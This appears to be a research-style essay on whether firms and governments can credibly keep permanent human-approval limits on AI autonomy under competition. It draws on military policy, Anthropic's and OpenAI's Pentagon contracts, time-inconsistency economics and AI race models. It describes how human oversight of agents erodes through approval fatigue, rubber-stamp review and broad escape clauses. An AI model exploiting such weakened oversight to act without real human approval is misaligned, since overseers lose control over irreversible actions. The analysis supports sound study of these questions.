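# Can organizations credibly commit to permanent limits on AI autonomy under competition?

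## What a permanent limit on AI autonomy is and what makes one credible

A permanent limit on AI autonomy is a rule with no end date that bars an AI system from taking a certain kind of action unless a person has decided on that action. The US military has had a policy on human control of weapons since 2012, and AI companies now put related limits into their contracts and products. These organizations usually have competitors, and an organization that lets its systems act alone can often work faster and more cheaply than one that waits for a person. Whether a limit can last under competition depends on exactly what the organization promised and what it would lose by breaking that promise.

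In the best-known example, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons when they met in Lima in November 2024, according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024).

Another limit comes from a seller. Anthropic has supplied its Claude models to the US Department of Defense, which has also called itself the Department of War since 2025. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that the company's contracts had never covered fully autonomous weapons, meaning those that "take humans out of the loop entirely and automate selecting and engaging ..."

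The most common limit on AI autonomy is a modest requirement to stop and ask the user before doing something the user cannot undo. Many AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out multi-step tasks, work this way. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a handbook on building such systems, lists deleting files, sending emails and making purchases as actions that always warrant approval.

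### What the rule forbids

Full automation means that an AI system decides on and carries out an action with no human decision on that action. People can disagree about how large "an action" is. The Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons, which the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) described when it came out, defined an autonomous weapon as one that after activation "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator." A commander who switches on such a weapon has made a decision about the weapon, and perhaps about an area or an hour, but not about the vehicle it hits, so the strike is fully automated. Some proposals are looser. *AI Guardrails Act* (2026), a summary from Senator Slotkin's office, describes a bill against autonomous lethal weapons "without human involvement" and explains that humans would dictate the "left and right parameters" of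 the use of force. Under that standard, someone who sets the parameters in the morning may have no part in any strike that afternoon.

A high-stakes action is one whose harm would be grave and hard or impossible to reverse. An agent that wipes a hospital's records and their backups takes such an action. Sending an email usually doesn't qualify because, although it can't be undone, it rarely does grave harm. A standing prohibition is a rule with no end date that forbids full automation of a named kind of high-stakes action. The system may still analyze, plan and recommend.

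The usual way to comply is to require a person to approve an action before the system carries it out. Supervision, in which a person watches the system and can step in or switch it off, is weaker, because the supervisor may notice a mistake too late to stop an irreversible action. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) ranks agents on five levels according to the user's role, and the top two levels reflect this difference. A user who is an approver is asked before a consequential action, whereas a user who is an observer can only monitor the agent and press an off switch. If an agent asks only after it has acted, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) calls this "notification rather than control." *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* also allows the user to be another AI system, but a standing prohibition requires a human approver.

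### Rules that look like prohibitions

In public discussion, several weaker arrangements are mistaken for permanent prohibitions. One is the default setting, which lasts only until someone changes it. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has five permission tiers, which *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes as ranging from asking for approval before every dangerous action to no checks at all. A user who tires of the prompts can switch tiers. Some agent products do have firmer limits. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), OpenAI's Operator asked for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, required active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and refused some high-risk operations entirely.

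The Lima affirmation is a statement of intent. Neither president accepted any inspection or penalty, and Biden left office two months later. A US statute can also be just a statement of intent. AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* reproduces a section of the defense act for fiscal 2025. The section contains a "statement of policy" that the use of AI "should not compromise" the principle of requiring positive human actions in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions, but it creates no offense. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reported that a Senate committee's draft of the 2027 act would categorically prohibit the use of AI for any decision to launch, but the draft was not yet law in mid-October.

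A conditional commitment is a promise to keep a limit as long as named others keep it too. It can be firm, but it lapses once one of the others defects. An escape clause states a condition under which the promiser may suspend or relax a rule without breaking it. The broader the condition, the less the rule restricts the promiser.

OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon shows how much a limit can depend on its wording. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) lists "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems" among the company's red lines. The contract language on the same page is narrower. It bars the system from directing such weapons on its own only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control." The department writes its own policy, so the customer controls part of the condition that limits it. *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and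 Autonomous Weapons* (2026), an appeal to Congress by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the Pentagon's directive does not define its standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" and that the Pentagon can rewrite the directive without a vote in Congress. OpenAI answers that its contract refers to the laws and policies as they stand today, so later changes would not loosen it. *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026) disputes this, citing the published wording and American contract law.

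### "Permanent" and "until reliable"

Many limits that sound firm depend on the current state of technology. Amodei wrote that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense," but that current systems "are simply not reliable enough" and the guardrails they would need "don't exist today." He also said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on making these systems more reliable. The limit is serious, and Anthropic held to it under threat, but the company's reasoning implies that it should end once the technology is good enough. In the same statement, Amodei rejected mass domestic surveillance as "incompatible with democratic values," an objection that better software would not weaken.

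The summary of the Slotkin bill makes a case for permanent limits. Senator Slotkin's office wrote that militaries must settle which decisions stay under human control "regardless of the merits of AI-enabled decision-making," because someone must be accountable for the use of lethal force. A person can accept this argument and still think a machine would make better decisions on average.

Permanent limits and limits that last only until AI is reliable call for different tests. A company that lifts an until-reliable limit after its systems have become reliable has kept its word. But such a limit is vulnerable because the organization judging reliability often gains from a favorable judgment, and because the question returns every year as capabilities rise. A permanent limit requires no such judgment, but its defenders must be willing to accept worse results for the sake of a principle, and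 they give up more as the systems improve.

### What makes a promise credible

A credible commitment is a promise that others have reason to believe, because the promiser either cannot break it or would lose more than they gained by breaking it. Sincerity is not enough, as an example in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) shows. A driver blocks a lane while waiting for a parking space. They would let the drivers behind them pass, but any of those drivers might take the space and none can prove they won't, so everyone waits, including those who would have left the space alone.

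A commitment device is an arrangement made in advance that removes the option of breaking a promise or increases the penalty for doing so. Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens but knew their song would make him steer for the rocks, so he had his crew tie him to the mast and plug their own ears with wax. The rope kept him from the helm, and the wax was just as important because it kept the crew from hearing any order to untie him. Organizations tend to adopt the first kind of restraint without the second, since a board that adopts a rule can usually tell the same staff to drop it. Economists call the underlying problem time inconsistency, which means that the plan that is best today will no longer be the planner's best choice when the time comes to carry it out.

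An organization that promises a permanent limit will face the choice between keeping and breaking it again and again, and a penalty that outweighs the gain from breaking it this year may be far too small in five years. Dafoe and colleagues list reputation, delegation, contracts and hardware as possible commitment devices, which differ in how much they depend on the promiser's continued goodwill. OpenAI, for instance, supplies the Pentagon only through the cloud and does not put its models on devices in the field, where they could run a weapon out of the company's sight. This restricts the Pentagon more than a contract clause alone would, but it does not prevent OpenAI from changing its own mind.

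The credibility of a limit therefore depends partly on who binds whom. A firm typically binds itself through a safety framework, a document that sets out how it will test for and handle severe risks from its AI models, but it can amend that document. A firm that tries to bind its customers, as Anthropic did, can withhold its product, but the customers can turn to a competitor. A regulator can impose the same burden on all firms at once, which removes some of the advantage of abandoning the limit, at least within its jurisdiction. A government that tries to bind its successors has the hardest task, because a later legislature can usually repeal what an earlier one enacted.

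### Two pressures and two ways to fail

Feng and colleagues argue that an agent's autonomy is a design decision separate from its capability, so even a highly capable agent can be required to consult its user before each action. If they are right, technical progress does not end a limit on autonomy unless people decide to lift it, which they do mostly for two kinds of reasons.

Rivalry is one pressure against keeping a limit on AI autonomy. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) expect autonomous, adaptive systems to have competitive advantages over systems with humans in the loop. They also count the difficulty of forming credible commitments among the main risk factors in a world of many AI agents. This is a forecast, and the size of the advantage surely varies by task. But an organization that believes the forecast has reason to fear being the last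 one still limiting its systems' autonomy.

The other pressure is that human review takes up a growing share of the time on each job as agents get faster, which would affect even a firm with no rivals. Suppose an agent needs two hours for a job and a person needs ten minutes to check it. Review takes up about 8 percent of the total time. If a better agent does the job in five minutes and the check still takes ten, review takes up two-thirds, and the reviewer looks like the bottleneck despite being no slower than before. Good review may also become harder to get. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply to agents a 1983 argument, known as the irony of automation, that the more a system does, the more its operators lose the skill and awareness they need when they have to step in.

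These pressures differ across the three examples. Nuclear launch decisions are so rare that human review adds almost no work over a year, and the temptation to automate them would come from fear of an adversary's speed. A programming agent may ask for permission many times in an afternoon, so the main pressure comes from the work of reviewing its requests. Both pressures apply to weapons. Designers can reduce some of the review work by narrowing what an agent may do without authorization and sending people only the decisions with large consequences, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) recommends. This is one reason to expect a narrow prohibition to outlast a broad one.

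A limit can erode in its text or in its use. It erodes in its text when the promiser weakens, suspends or removes the rule. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update to the Pentagon's directive within 90 days and a review every year after that, to keep pace with AI capabilities. An update could tighten the rule or loosen it. Some weapons can already operate fully autonomously, and only doctrine and policy keep them in semi-autonomous use, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. A change of wording could therefore be enough to allow fully autonomous use of those weapons.

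A limit erodes in practice when its text stays the same but the human decision it requires becomes a formality. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* warns that approval becomes "largely formal" unless reviewers have usable evidence, time, authority to intervene and a way to change the outcome. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue," in which users who face repeated prompts stop paying attention to what they approve. Their position paper draws partly on developers' own accounts and on research into older kinds of automation, so it is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* likewise reports that per-action oversight is "already showing strain."

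Outsiders can detect when a written limit has been weakened by comparing two versions of the document. To detect when human review has weakened in practice, they need records of how long reviewers looked, how often they refused and whether they noticed planted errors, and few organizations publish these. A safeguard that protects only the wording may even hide the problem, since tired reviewers can keep approving requests with little scrutiny while the written rule stays the same.

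### How far the evidence transfers

Few studies measure bans on full automation directly. Much of the available evidence concerns related promises, above all pledges to pause AI development, which are an imperfect comparison. A developer that pauses gives up a whole product for as long as the pause lasts, while one that keeps human approval gives up some speed on one class of actions. Judging only by what the developer gives up, the narrower promise should be easier to keep. But a company that resumes a paused project makes one conspicuous decision, which employees and journalists may notice, whereas human approval can fade through thousands of small, unannounced decisions.

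Other kinds of evidence also have gaps. Records of how long legislatures and central banks keep fixed rules can show when those rules are formally weakened, but a rule may be listed as in force long after officials have stopped applying it. Laboratory games can isolate the effect of rivalry on a promise, but they usually involve small sums and no tired reviewers. Usage data from programming agents comes closest to showing how approval works in practice, but most of what those agents ask permission to do is neither grave nor irreversible. A person who approves a file edit without checking it might still stop and think before approving a military strike.

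## Theory: why a rule that was wise when made gets broken later

An organization can adopt a rule sincerely and later break it, even if it has learned nothing new in between. Economists explained how this happens first in household spending and later in central banking, and much of their reasoning also applies to a firm that promises to require human approval.

### Plans that their own makers abandon

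Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, imagined a person who plans how to use up a fixed stock of goods over some years and gives distant pleasures less weight than near ones. If the weight shrinks by the same percentage with every extra year of delay, the person will still prefer the plan when they look at it again next year. Otherwise, they will generally want to change it, even if their means and desires turn out exactly as they expected.

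Suppose a person gives today's pleasures a weight of 1, next year's 0.5 and those of the year after 0.45, and that savings earn 20 percent a year. Today, the person prefers to save next year, because spending 1 unit then has a weighted value of 0.5, while saving it and spending 1.2 units a year later has a value of 0.54. When next year arrives, spending the unit immediately has a value of 1 and saving it has a value of only 0.6, so the person now prefers to spend.

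Strotz supposed that most people start out giving extra weight to the present, and he noticed that they often resolve to change next month rather than now. Organizations can make the same mistake with limits on AI autonomy, because promising that a future system will always wait for a person's approval requires almost no sacrifice until that system exists.

According to Strotz, a person who foresees the problem can respond in two ways. One is precommitment, his term for using a commitment device. He had his university salary paid over twelve months instead of nine, although he could have used the interest. The other is to give up the ideal plan and choose the best plan they will actually follow. For an organization, that would mean promising less, such as a three-year limit it expects to keep.

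### When other people act on the promise

Strotz's consumer lets down only themselves by abandoning a plan, but governments and firms make promises that other people rely on. A government or firm can have reason to break such a promise later even if its preferences never change.

According to the review *Rules versus discretion in monetary policy*, the argument for binding rules looked weak until 1977, because a government could adopt any good policy at its own discretion. Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed the flaw in this reasoning in *Rules Rather than Discretion*. In their simplest example, society is best off if nobody builds on a flood plain, but once houses stand there, dams and levees are worth their cost. The government announces that it will build no dams. People can see that this policy will stop making sense once the houses are up, so they build, and the government then puts in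 the dams. That is the best choice once the houses exist, but society is worse off than if nobody had built there.

In the general version, a government sets policy in two periods. What people do in the first period depends partly on the policy they expect in the second. By the second period, those choices are fixed. A government that then picks the best available policy ignores how people's expectations of that policy affected their earlier choices. The best plan made at the start would have taken that effect into account. The two policies are the same only if early choices don't depend on expected later policy or have no effect on the final result.

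Kydland and Prescott stress that the policymakers in their account are not "stupid or evil", or shortsighted. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, notes that the result is surprising because it holds even in a society of identical households, where no conflict of interest could explain a broken promise. So a firm does not solve the problem by being sincere or by bringing in better-intentioned managers.

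### An inflation example, step by step

Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, turned the argument into a model in which one can measure the temptation to break a rule against the penalty. A central bank chooses inflation each year. Inflation is costly, but inflation that people did not expect brings a benefit, such as lower unemployment. The cost in any year is

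(a/2)π² − b(π − πᵉ)

where π is actual inflation, πᵉ is the inflation people expected, a measures how much inflation hurts and b how much a surprise helps.

Suppose a = 1 and b = 4, again invented numbers, and people expect no inflation. If the bank delivers none, its net gain is zero. If it creates 4 percent, the inflation does 8 units of harm and the surprise brings 16 units of benefit, for a net gain of 8. This is the best the bank can do, because beyond 4 percent any further inflation does more harm than the added surprise does good.

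People can do this calculation too, so they come to expect 4 percent inflation and write it into their wage contracts. The bank's 4 percent then surprises nobody and produces a loss of 8. Going back to zero would be worse, since inflation below what people expected would produce a loss of 16. The economy is stuck with 4 percent inflation and no benefit from it, while a bank that could bind itself in advance would have had zero inflation and no loss.

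Barro and Gordon then ask whether reputation could keep the bank to a zero-inflation rule without a binding constraint. They assume that if the bank breaks the rule, people expect 4 percent inflation the following year and then trust the bank again. Breaking the rule gains the bank 8 now and loses it 8 next year. If the bank weights next year's losses at 80 percent of this year's, the loss counts as only 6.4 today, so the bank breaks the rule. In this model, the zero-inflation rule always fails if the bank gives the future less weight than the present, though Barro and Gordon note that it may survive with other cost functions.

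A slightly looser rule does hold. The strictest rule the bank will keep is inflation of (b/a)(1 − q)/(1 + q), where q is the weight on next year, or about 0.44 percent in the example. Relaxing the rule a little quickly reduces the temptation to break it but hardly changes what the bank would lose by breaking it. At 0.44 percent, both are about 6.3. By analogy, a firm may keep a ban on fully automating a few grave actions even if it would not keep a ban on fully automating every action an agent can't undo.

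Withholding trust for longer would also help. If people withheld it for two years instead of one, the loss in the example would rise to about 11.5, and even the zero rule would hold. But the model does not determine how long people withhold trust, and Barro and Gordon admit they have no satisfactory way to settle it. They also suspect that very long punishments would be unwise where outsiders sometimes mistake bad luck for cheating.

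Emergencies make the rule harder to keep. In a war, a government gains more from surprise inflation and cares less about later years, when it would bear the penalty for breaking the rule. A military under attack would face similar pressure to break a limit on autonomous weapons.

### The same steps for a promise of human approval

A firm that sells AI agents to hospitals faces the central bank's problem if it promises that one of its reviewers will approve every deletion of patient records. Once the hospitals have given the agent access, retrained their staff and let their own checks lapse, the firm can save money by dropping the review, and for a while the hospitals will go on paying as before. Dropping the review corresponds to the central bank's surprise inflation. Hospitals that expect it will keep their own checks or refuse to connect the agent, so the firm loses business that it could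 have won with a binding commitment. Concern for its reputation will lead the firm to keep its promise if the business it would lose after breaking the promise is worth more than the savings.

The comparison is too favorable to the firm in some respects. Barro and Gordon's central bank wants what the public wants, whereas a firm that drops review keeps the savings and leaves much of the harm with patients. The public also sees the inflation rate every year, but a hospital cannot easily see whether a reviewer read a request or just clicked on it. If the hospital has only a one-in-four chance of noticing, the firm's expected loss of business is a quarter of what it would be if detection were certain. Reputation therefore discourages a firm from weakening the written rule much more than it discourages lax review. It is a weak deterrent in either case if the hospital cannot switch suppliers.

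As a remedy, Kydland and Prescott proposed simple rules, so that everyone could tell when a policymaker departed from them, and a two-year delay before changes to the rules took effect. A delay works because the gain from breaking a promise comes from acting after others have relied on it. If the firm had to give two years' notice before dropping human approval, the hospitals could rebuild their own checks first. Sweden had a similar safeguard before 1914. Its parliament could change the laws on the gold standard only by passing the same decision twice with an election in between (Bordo and Kydland 1992, *The Gold Standard as a Rule*).

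### When the cost of keeping the rule grows

A notice period prevents an organization from breaking a rule by surprise, but it doesn't help when the rule becomes harder to keep every year. In Barro and Gordon's model, the temptation to break the rule varies from year to year around a fixed average. The burden of requiring human approval may instead keep growing as agents get faster.

Suppose, as an invented example, that customers' trust that a firm will keep its limit is worth 10 a year to the firm, in any unit of money. Keeping the limit costs 4 in the first year, in reviewers' pay and lost speed, and 25 percent more each year after that. After t years the annual cost is 4 × 1.25ᵗ. It reaches 5 after one year and 7.8 after three, and it passes 10 after about 4.1 years. From then on the firm loses money by keeping the limit. A firm that plans ahead would also drop the limit at that point,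 because keeping it is profitable until then.

Now suppose a regulator charges the firm 10 for every year in which it breaks the rule. The firm would then lose 20 by breaking the rule instead of 10, but the cost of keeping it passes 20 after about 7.2 years, so the charge delays the break by only 3.1 years. Each further doubling of the loss adds another 3.1 years.

| Yearly penalty for breaking the rule | Total at stake each year | Firm abandons the limit after |
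|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4.1 years |
| 10 | 20 | 7.2 years |
| 30 | 40 | 10.3 years |
| 70 | 80 | 13.4 years |

To keep the firm compliant for 30 years, a fixed penalty would have to be about 3,200 a year. When the cost of following a rule grows exponentially, a fixed penalty only delays the point at which the firm breaks it. To keep working, the penalty has to grow with that cost. A penalty that started at 4 and rose by 25 percent a year would cover the whole cost of compliance indefinitely, with no help from reputation. A regulator could get close to this by setting the fine as a multiple of what the firm saves by skipping review, whereas a fine fixed in dollars by statute would gradually become too small to deter the firm.

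The result depends on the assumed growth rates. No cost rises by 25 percent a year forever, and if this one leveled off at 9, the firm would never leave. Trust may also become more valuable as agents take on more important work. If its value rose by 10 percent a year, the firm would stay for about 7.2 years even without a penalty, and if it rose as fast as the cost, the firm would stay permanently. Rivals can also change the result by making it more expensive to wait for a person.

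### Customers who pay for permanence

The firm in the illustration earns 10 a year because its customers value each year of protection separately. Some customers instead need the limit to last, such as a hospital network designing a records system for twenty years of use. If the network's managers can do the calculation above, they know that the firm will drop the limit in the fifth year, so they will pay nothing extra for it. The firm then has no extra revenue to offset the first year's cost of 4, and it drops the limit at once.

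The yearly penalty of 10 does not restore the lost trust, because customers can also foresee that the firm would break the rule at 7.2 years. The trust is still worth nothing to the firm, and the penalty alone keeps the firm to the rule for 4.1 years.

Kydland and Prescott suspected that something like this was happening in the energy market of the 1970s. They thought investors expected a broken promise, in the form of later price controls, and were already reducing supply by holding back from new sources of oil.

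Barro and Gordon describe a related way that a promise can fail. If everyone knows the last year in which a promise matters, the promiser has no reason to keep it that year, since nobody can punish a breach afterward. People expect the breach, so there is no trust left to protect in the year before, and the promise fails in that year too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier year, so the promise fails from the first year.

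These results assume very well-informed customers, but nobody knows how fast the cost of review will grow, and an uncertain end date damages a promise less than a known one. In Barro and Gordon's model, a chance that the relationship will end each year has the same effect as a lower weight on the future, so it weakens the promise but doesn't destroy it. They also cite work in which a promise can remain credible even with a known end date, because the public is unsure what the promiser wants. Customers who think a firm might keep its limit on principle would still pay something for it. Even so, Strotz's advice to choose plans one will follow suggests that a firm that expects to drop its limit in five years would do better to sell a four-year limit openly.

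### The case against rigid rules

Broken promises do serious harm, yet people and governments don't bind themselves more tightly. Strotz's explanation was that people don't know what they will want or what opportunities they will have, so they accept some losses to keep their options open. *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule* (Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan, 1992) gives a similar reason for governments' reluctance to commit firmly to an exchange rate. Abandoning a stronger commitment carries a larger penalty, and policymakers hold back because they may one day need to abandon it.

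A rule may someday require the wrong act. Suppose a hospital forbids its security agent to wipe any server without human approval, because a wipe is irreversible and may destroy records. An attacker then spreads through the network in seconds, and wiping three infected servers would save the other three hundred. No one can answer the agent's request in time, so following a rule meant to prevent irreversible harm now causes some.

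A rule-maker could try to list such exceptions in advance. Flood and Isard (1988), in *Monetary Policy Strategies*, argue that this works for recurring events, because policymakers learn how to respond and can write the response down, but not for rare events such as wars, market panics or what they call "horizon-expanding inventions." A long list of exceptions would also make it hard for outsiders to tell whether the policymaker was following the rule. Economists have kept debating the right balance between rules and discretion. Kocherlakota (2016), in *Rules versus Discretion*, reports and reconsiders a broad consensus among academic macroeconomists in favor of policies that closely track rules set in advance.

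### Rules with a costly way out

Flood and Isard proposed a compromise in which the central bank follows a simple rule that anyone can check and may override it in abnormal times, but incurs a penalty whenever it does. The penalty might be a cut in bonuses or, as they put it, "endless Congressional testimony." It has to be severe enough to stop the bank from overriding the rule in ordinary times, but mild enough to let it do so in a real crisis.

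Their formulas show how a rule with an override can beat both a rigid rule and full discretion. In another example with invented numbers, the bank's standing temptation to inflate is 3, shocks of any size between −8 and 8 are equally likely, and inflation and output have equal weight. A rigid rule of never responding to shocks has an expected loss of 30.3. Full discretion does a little better, at 28.7, because the bank can respond to shocks, although it also inflates for no good reason. If the bank keeps the rule for the smaller half of the shocks and overrides it for the larger half, the expected loss falls to 24. *Simple Rules, Discretion and Monetary Policy* (Flood and Isard, 1989) reaches the same conclusion for rules that already respond to some circumstances.

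The mixture does better partly because people believe it. They expect the bank to expand the money supply by only 1, compared with 3 under full discretion, because they know the rule will hold half the time. They would have less reason to believe a supposedly unbreakable rule if they thought the bank would abandon it in the first bad crisis.

An escape clause loses its advantage over a rigid rule if the temptation is large compared with the shocks. In this example, a rigid rule is best once the standing temptation reaches 8. The temptation to bypass human approval may grow every year. As it does, the argument for an escape clause weakens, but the organization will probably ask for a wider one.

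Susanne Lohmann reached a similar result with a different model. In *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992), a government appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does, and keeps the right to dismiss the banker, though it takes a loss if it does so. Dismissal isn't worth the loss after a small shock, so the banker can resist pressure from the government. An extreme shock makes the threat of dismissal credible, and the banker gives in.

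The best historical example is the gold standard, under which a country promised to exchange its currency for gold at a fixed price. Bordo and Kydland argue that the leading countries understood this as a rule with an exception for war. A government could suspend the exchange to pay for a war, and people expected it to return to gold at the old price afterward.

Britain twice suspended gold payments and later resumed them at the old price. In February 1797, after a run on the country banks and under threat of a French invasion, the government freed the Bank of England from having to pay gold for its notes. The order recommended resuming by June, but the suspension lasted until 1821. Britain then returned at the old price despite opposition from farmers and manufacturers hurt by falling prices. It suspended payments again in the First World War and returned at the old price in 1925. Suspending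 and then resuming payments may have made Britain's promise to pay gold more believable, and Bordo and Kydland think the first return may have made the First World War easier to finance. Britain covered about 64 percent of its spending on that war with bonds, compared with about 41 percent in the wars against France.

Italy kept to the gold standard less consistently, leaving in 1866, returning in 1883 and leaving again in 1894. During its first period off gold, investors demanded yields over 2 percentage points higher on Italian government bonds than on French ones. The gap was close to zero while Italy was back on gold.

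### Who decides that the emergency has come

An escape clause strengthens a rule only if the promiser can't use it whenever it likes. The gold standard met this condition because everyone could see whether there was a war. Flood and Isard's central bank decides for itself when to override the rule, but it incurs a penalty whatever its reasons. If the promiser alone decides whether the condition holds and faces no penalty for using the clause, it can abandon the rule whenever that is convenient, so people will expect it to behave as if there were no rule. In the example above, the probability that the bank follows the rule would fall to zero and the expected loss would return to 28.7.

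Lohmann (2003), in *Why Do Institutions Matter?*, describes how an exception meant for emergencies gets stretched to cover other cases. Suppose a government tells its central bank to keep inflation at 2 percent except when circumstances justify something else. Recessions, bank runs and wars would qualify, but the government might also use the exception to help itself get re-elected. In her account, a commitment holds only if some audience can notice a breach and punish it, and audiences differ in what they can judge. Millions of voters can distinguish only a few situations, such as war and peace, while a small group of specialists can follow a more complicated excuse and forgive the breach if the excuse is sound. An escape clause therefore needs either a trigger that the public can recognize or a body of experts with access to the evidence.

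Even the gold standard had this weakness. After the war with France ended in 1815, the Bank of England kept asking for more time to resume gold payments, and Bordo and Kydland count those delays as departures from the rule. They also discuss governments that change the terms of the standard and call the change technical. Such a change does little harm if the public believes new information justified it, but if the public suspects an excuse, it will expect more changes like it.

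A firm that requires human approval could write an escape clause that passes these tests. The clause might let an agent act alone if no reviewer answers within a minute during an attack, but require the firm to report each use to an outside auditor and pay a set fee. A clause that applies when "the company determines that review is no longer necessary for safety" fails, because outsiders see neither the evidence nor a cost. The same tests apply to the escape clause in Anthropic's safety framework.

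The gold standard's exception also relied on wars ending. A clause that lets a firm drop human approval while its rivals do without it could last indefinitely, because the competition may never stop. Reinstating human approval may also be harder than returning to gold was for Britain, which could do so by restoring an old price. After several years without human approval, a firm may have no one left who remembers how to review the agent's work.

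## Theory: what rivals do to a promise

A firm may also break a promise because of what its competitors do or what it fears they will do. Suppose two firms sell AI agents to hospitals, with invented yearly profits. If both require human approval before an agent deletes patient records, each earns 6. If only one drops the requirement, it can cut its price and earns 8, while the other earns 2. If both drop it, most of the savings go to the hospitals, which trust the products less, and each firm earns 3.

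| | B keeps approval | B drops approval |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps approval | A earns 6, B earns 6 | A earns 2, B earns 8 |
| A drops approval | A earns 8, B earns 2 | A earns 3, B earns 3 |

Firm A earns more by dropping approval whatever B does: 8 instead of 6 if B keeps it, and 3 instead of 2 if B drops it. B faces the same choice. Both therefore drop approval and earn 3 each, although they would earn 6 each if both kept it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

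### Promises with and without a condition

Suppose A binds itself to keep human approval forever, whatever B does. B can then earn 6 by keeping approval or 8 by dropping it, so B drops it. A's promise is fully credible, but A earns 2 instead of the 3 it would have earned without the promise. If hospitals switch to B's cheaper product, fewer deletions will get human approval each year, even though A keeps its promise.

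A conditional commitment gives B a reason to keep approval. A promises to keep approval for as long as B does. If A finds out that B has dropped approval, A drops it too and B earns 3. If A doesn't find out, B earns 8. If the probability of detection is p, B can expect to earn 8 − 5p by dropping approval, compared with 6 by keeping it. B therefore does better by keeping approval when p is above 0.4.

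The general formula for the lowest detection probability that works is

(T − C) / (T − R)

where T is the profit from dropping approval unnoticed, C the profit when both firms keep it and R the profit when both drop it. If human review becomes more expensive relative to automation and T rises from 8 to 12, the required probability rises to two thirds. At T = 30 it is 89 percent. Inspections that once deterred cheating can therefore become too weak even if the inspectors do their work as well as before.

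AI executives have described their position as conditional on what their rivals do. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. He answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed but said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement." *Racing to Ruin*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), starts from this exchange.

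A conditional commitment needs some initial trust, because if each firm expects the other to stop requiring approval, both will stop. It can also collapse if one firm wrongly concludes that the other has cheated. If the chance of that is 5 percent each year, the commitment has only about a 60 percent chance of lasting ten years.

The threat behind it must also be believable. A's threat is believable in the example because A earns 3 by retaliating and only 2 by continuing to require approval. But a firm that objects on principle to unsupervised deletions would keep requiring approval anyway, and if B knows this, B can drop approval without fear of retaliation. This is a problem for permanent limits, because a firm that would never abandon its limit cannot credibly threaten to do so.

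An outside penalty avoids the problem. If a contract or a regulator charges B 5 for each detected breach, and a breach has a 0.4 chance of being detected, B can expect to earn 8 − 2 = 6 by dropping approval. That is no more than B earns by keeping approval, and A never has to give up its own limit.

### Whether the dilemma is real

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) presents an early formal model of an AI race, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates. Each team decides how much safety to give up for speed, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's level of safety determines the chance of a disaster that destroys all the value of the technology. Cutting safety improves a team's chance of winning but also encourages the others to do the same. The teams choose only once, so none of them can observe a rival's restraint and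 reward it, which rules out conditional commitments.

Some writers doubt that AI competition is a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) attributes the prisoner's dilemma view to people who favor racing toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at least as well as people. It argues that racing is against a competitor's own interest because rapid development is dangerous and racing makes opponents more likely to race.

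The disagreement matters for a firm considering a promise on its own. Suppose a firm that drops approval alone risks a scandal, which reduces its expected profit from 8 to 5, and the other profits stay the same. Each firm now prefers to keep approval if its rival keeps it, since 6 is more than 5, but still prefers to drop it if its rival drops it. An unconditional promise by A now works, because B knows A will keep approval and so earns most by keeping it too. Without the promise, each firm would keep approval only if it thought the other at least 50 percent likely to do so.

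### When restraint by one firm slows the others

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Putting more into speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first but leaves less for safety. As more firms compete, the industry puts a larger share of its resources into speed, and the risk of catastrophe rises. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she teaches, that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part in the race, so the firm may as well try to win.

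According to UChicago Harris, the model also implies that if one company convincingly commits to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too, which can leave all of them better off. A statement of intent alone would not have that effect.

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh show how one firm's decision to stop can lead its rival to stop too. In their model, two firms advance their technology until each decides to stop for good, and every advance at the frontier risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits. If one firm stops, the remaining risk depends only on the other, which can end it by stopping. The other firm prefers to stop once the risk is high enough relative to the profit from further progress. If firms see each other's decisions immediately, the first to stop can count on the second to follow, and Fudenberg and Koh prove that the race then ends at or before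 a definite level of technology.

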